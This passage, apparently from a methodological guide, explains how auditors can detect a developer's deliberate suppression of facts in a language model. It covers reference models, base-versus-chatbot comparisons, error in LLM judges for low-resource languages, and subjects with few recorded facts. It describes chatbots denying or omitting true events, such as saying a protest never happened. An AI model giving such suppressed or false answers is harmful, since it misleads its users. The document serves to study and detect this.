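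Using several reference models from different countries and developers reduces this risk, provided that none derives from the suspected model. The auditor should report each comparison separately. Scores on questions asked with source articles also help to check the reference models. The reference model in the example answered 91 per cent of the sensitive questions when it had the articles, so it can't be refusing many of them outright.

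Differences in training data can also look like deliberate suppression by a developer. Models from a particular country often have an advantage on local facts in that country's main language. Zhang and colleagues found that two models from the United Arab Emirates did better in Arabic than in English on Arab cultural questions, by 0.82 units of ability, while other models did slightly worse in Arabic, by 0.12. A Chinese developer might collect many pages about Tibetan bridges but few about protests, because censors had removed the protest pages from the Chinese web. Its model would then show a large closed-book drop even if the developer had restricted nothing.

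If the developer has released the suspected model's base version, from before fine-tuning, the auditor can also compare the two versions. Both were pretrained on the same text, so if the base version completes a sentence with the correct date of a protest but the finished chatbot's output is that the protest never happened, later training is a likely cause. The auditor needs to run the same comparison on harmless questions, because fine-tuning can change a model's accuracy on any fact.

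### Grading answers in a low-resource language

Language models are least reliable as judges in languages whose native speakers are hardest to find, but auditors will be tempted to use them because grading 32,000 replies by hand is expensive. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used AI judges in multilingual research. One found poor consistency across 25 languages, with an average kappa of about 0.3, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people did, especially in languages with less text. Eight papers did not check the judge against people or known answers, and none of the 33 covered an Indigenous American or Pacific Island language.

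Even an impartial judge can hide suppression if it makes many mistakes. If it rejects a share a of the correct answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones, at the same rates for both models and both sets, then:

Measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

A judge that rejects 10 per cent of correct Tibetan answers and accepts 30 per cent of wrong ones would shrink an 18-point gap to about 11. If it accepts smooth, official-sounding evasions more often than other wrong answers, the gap will shrink further.

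A judge that favours one model's style is a more serious problem, because extra questions do not remove the error. Anand measured this using 350,000 judgements of chatbot replies. On one benchmark, two judges with 30 questions were as reliable as one judge with 77, and a single judge could not reach a slightly higher reliability target with any number of questions. Giving judges the benchmark's own instructions, a wider scale and reference answers also cut the number of judges needed on the same prompts from 18 to 3.

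Each judge should therefore receive the correct answer and decide whether the reply states it, instead of rating the reply's general quality. The judges should come from different developers, and none should be a model that may censor the subject. Native speakers should grade a random sample from every cell without knowing which model wrote each reply. The auditor can use their grades to estimate a and b separately for each model and type of question.

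### Subjects with too few facts

Some subjects have too few recorded facts for this design. With only 12 political facts about a county, the margin for the closed-book comparison would be about 55 points. Rewording each question ten times would not help much, because the 120 versions would still test only 12 facts. Romanou and colleagues excluded countries with fewer than 30 region-specific questions from one of their comparisons for a similar reason.

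The auditor could combine the questions about several counties, but the result would describe the whole group and might miss a restriction on one county. Comparing the two models question by question can still detect a very uneven result. For example, the reference model might be right on all six questions where the two models differ. If each model were equally likely to be right on each of these questions, the chance of either model getting all six would be about 3 per cent. This result would show only that the reference model did better, not that the suspected model was suppressing information, because the suspected model might also do worse on harmless facts about the same county.

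When so few facts are available, supplying documents is more useful than testing recall. The auditor can give both models matched articles about the county's political and harmless events, then publish all the replies so readers can see any omissions. These cases cannot show how often the model leaves out facts on other subjects.
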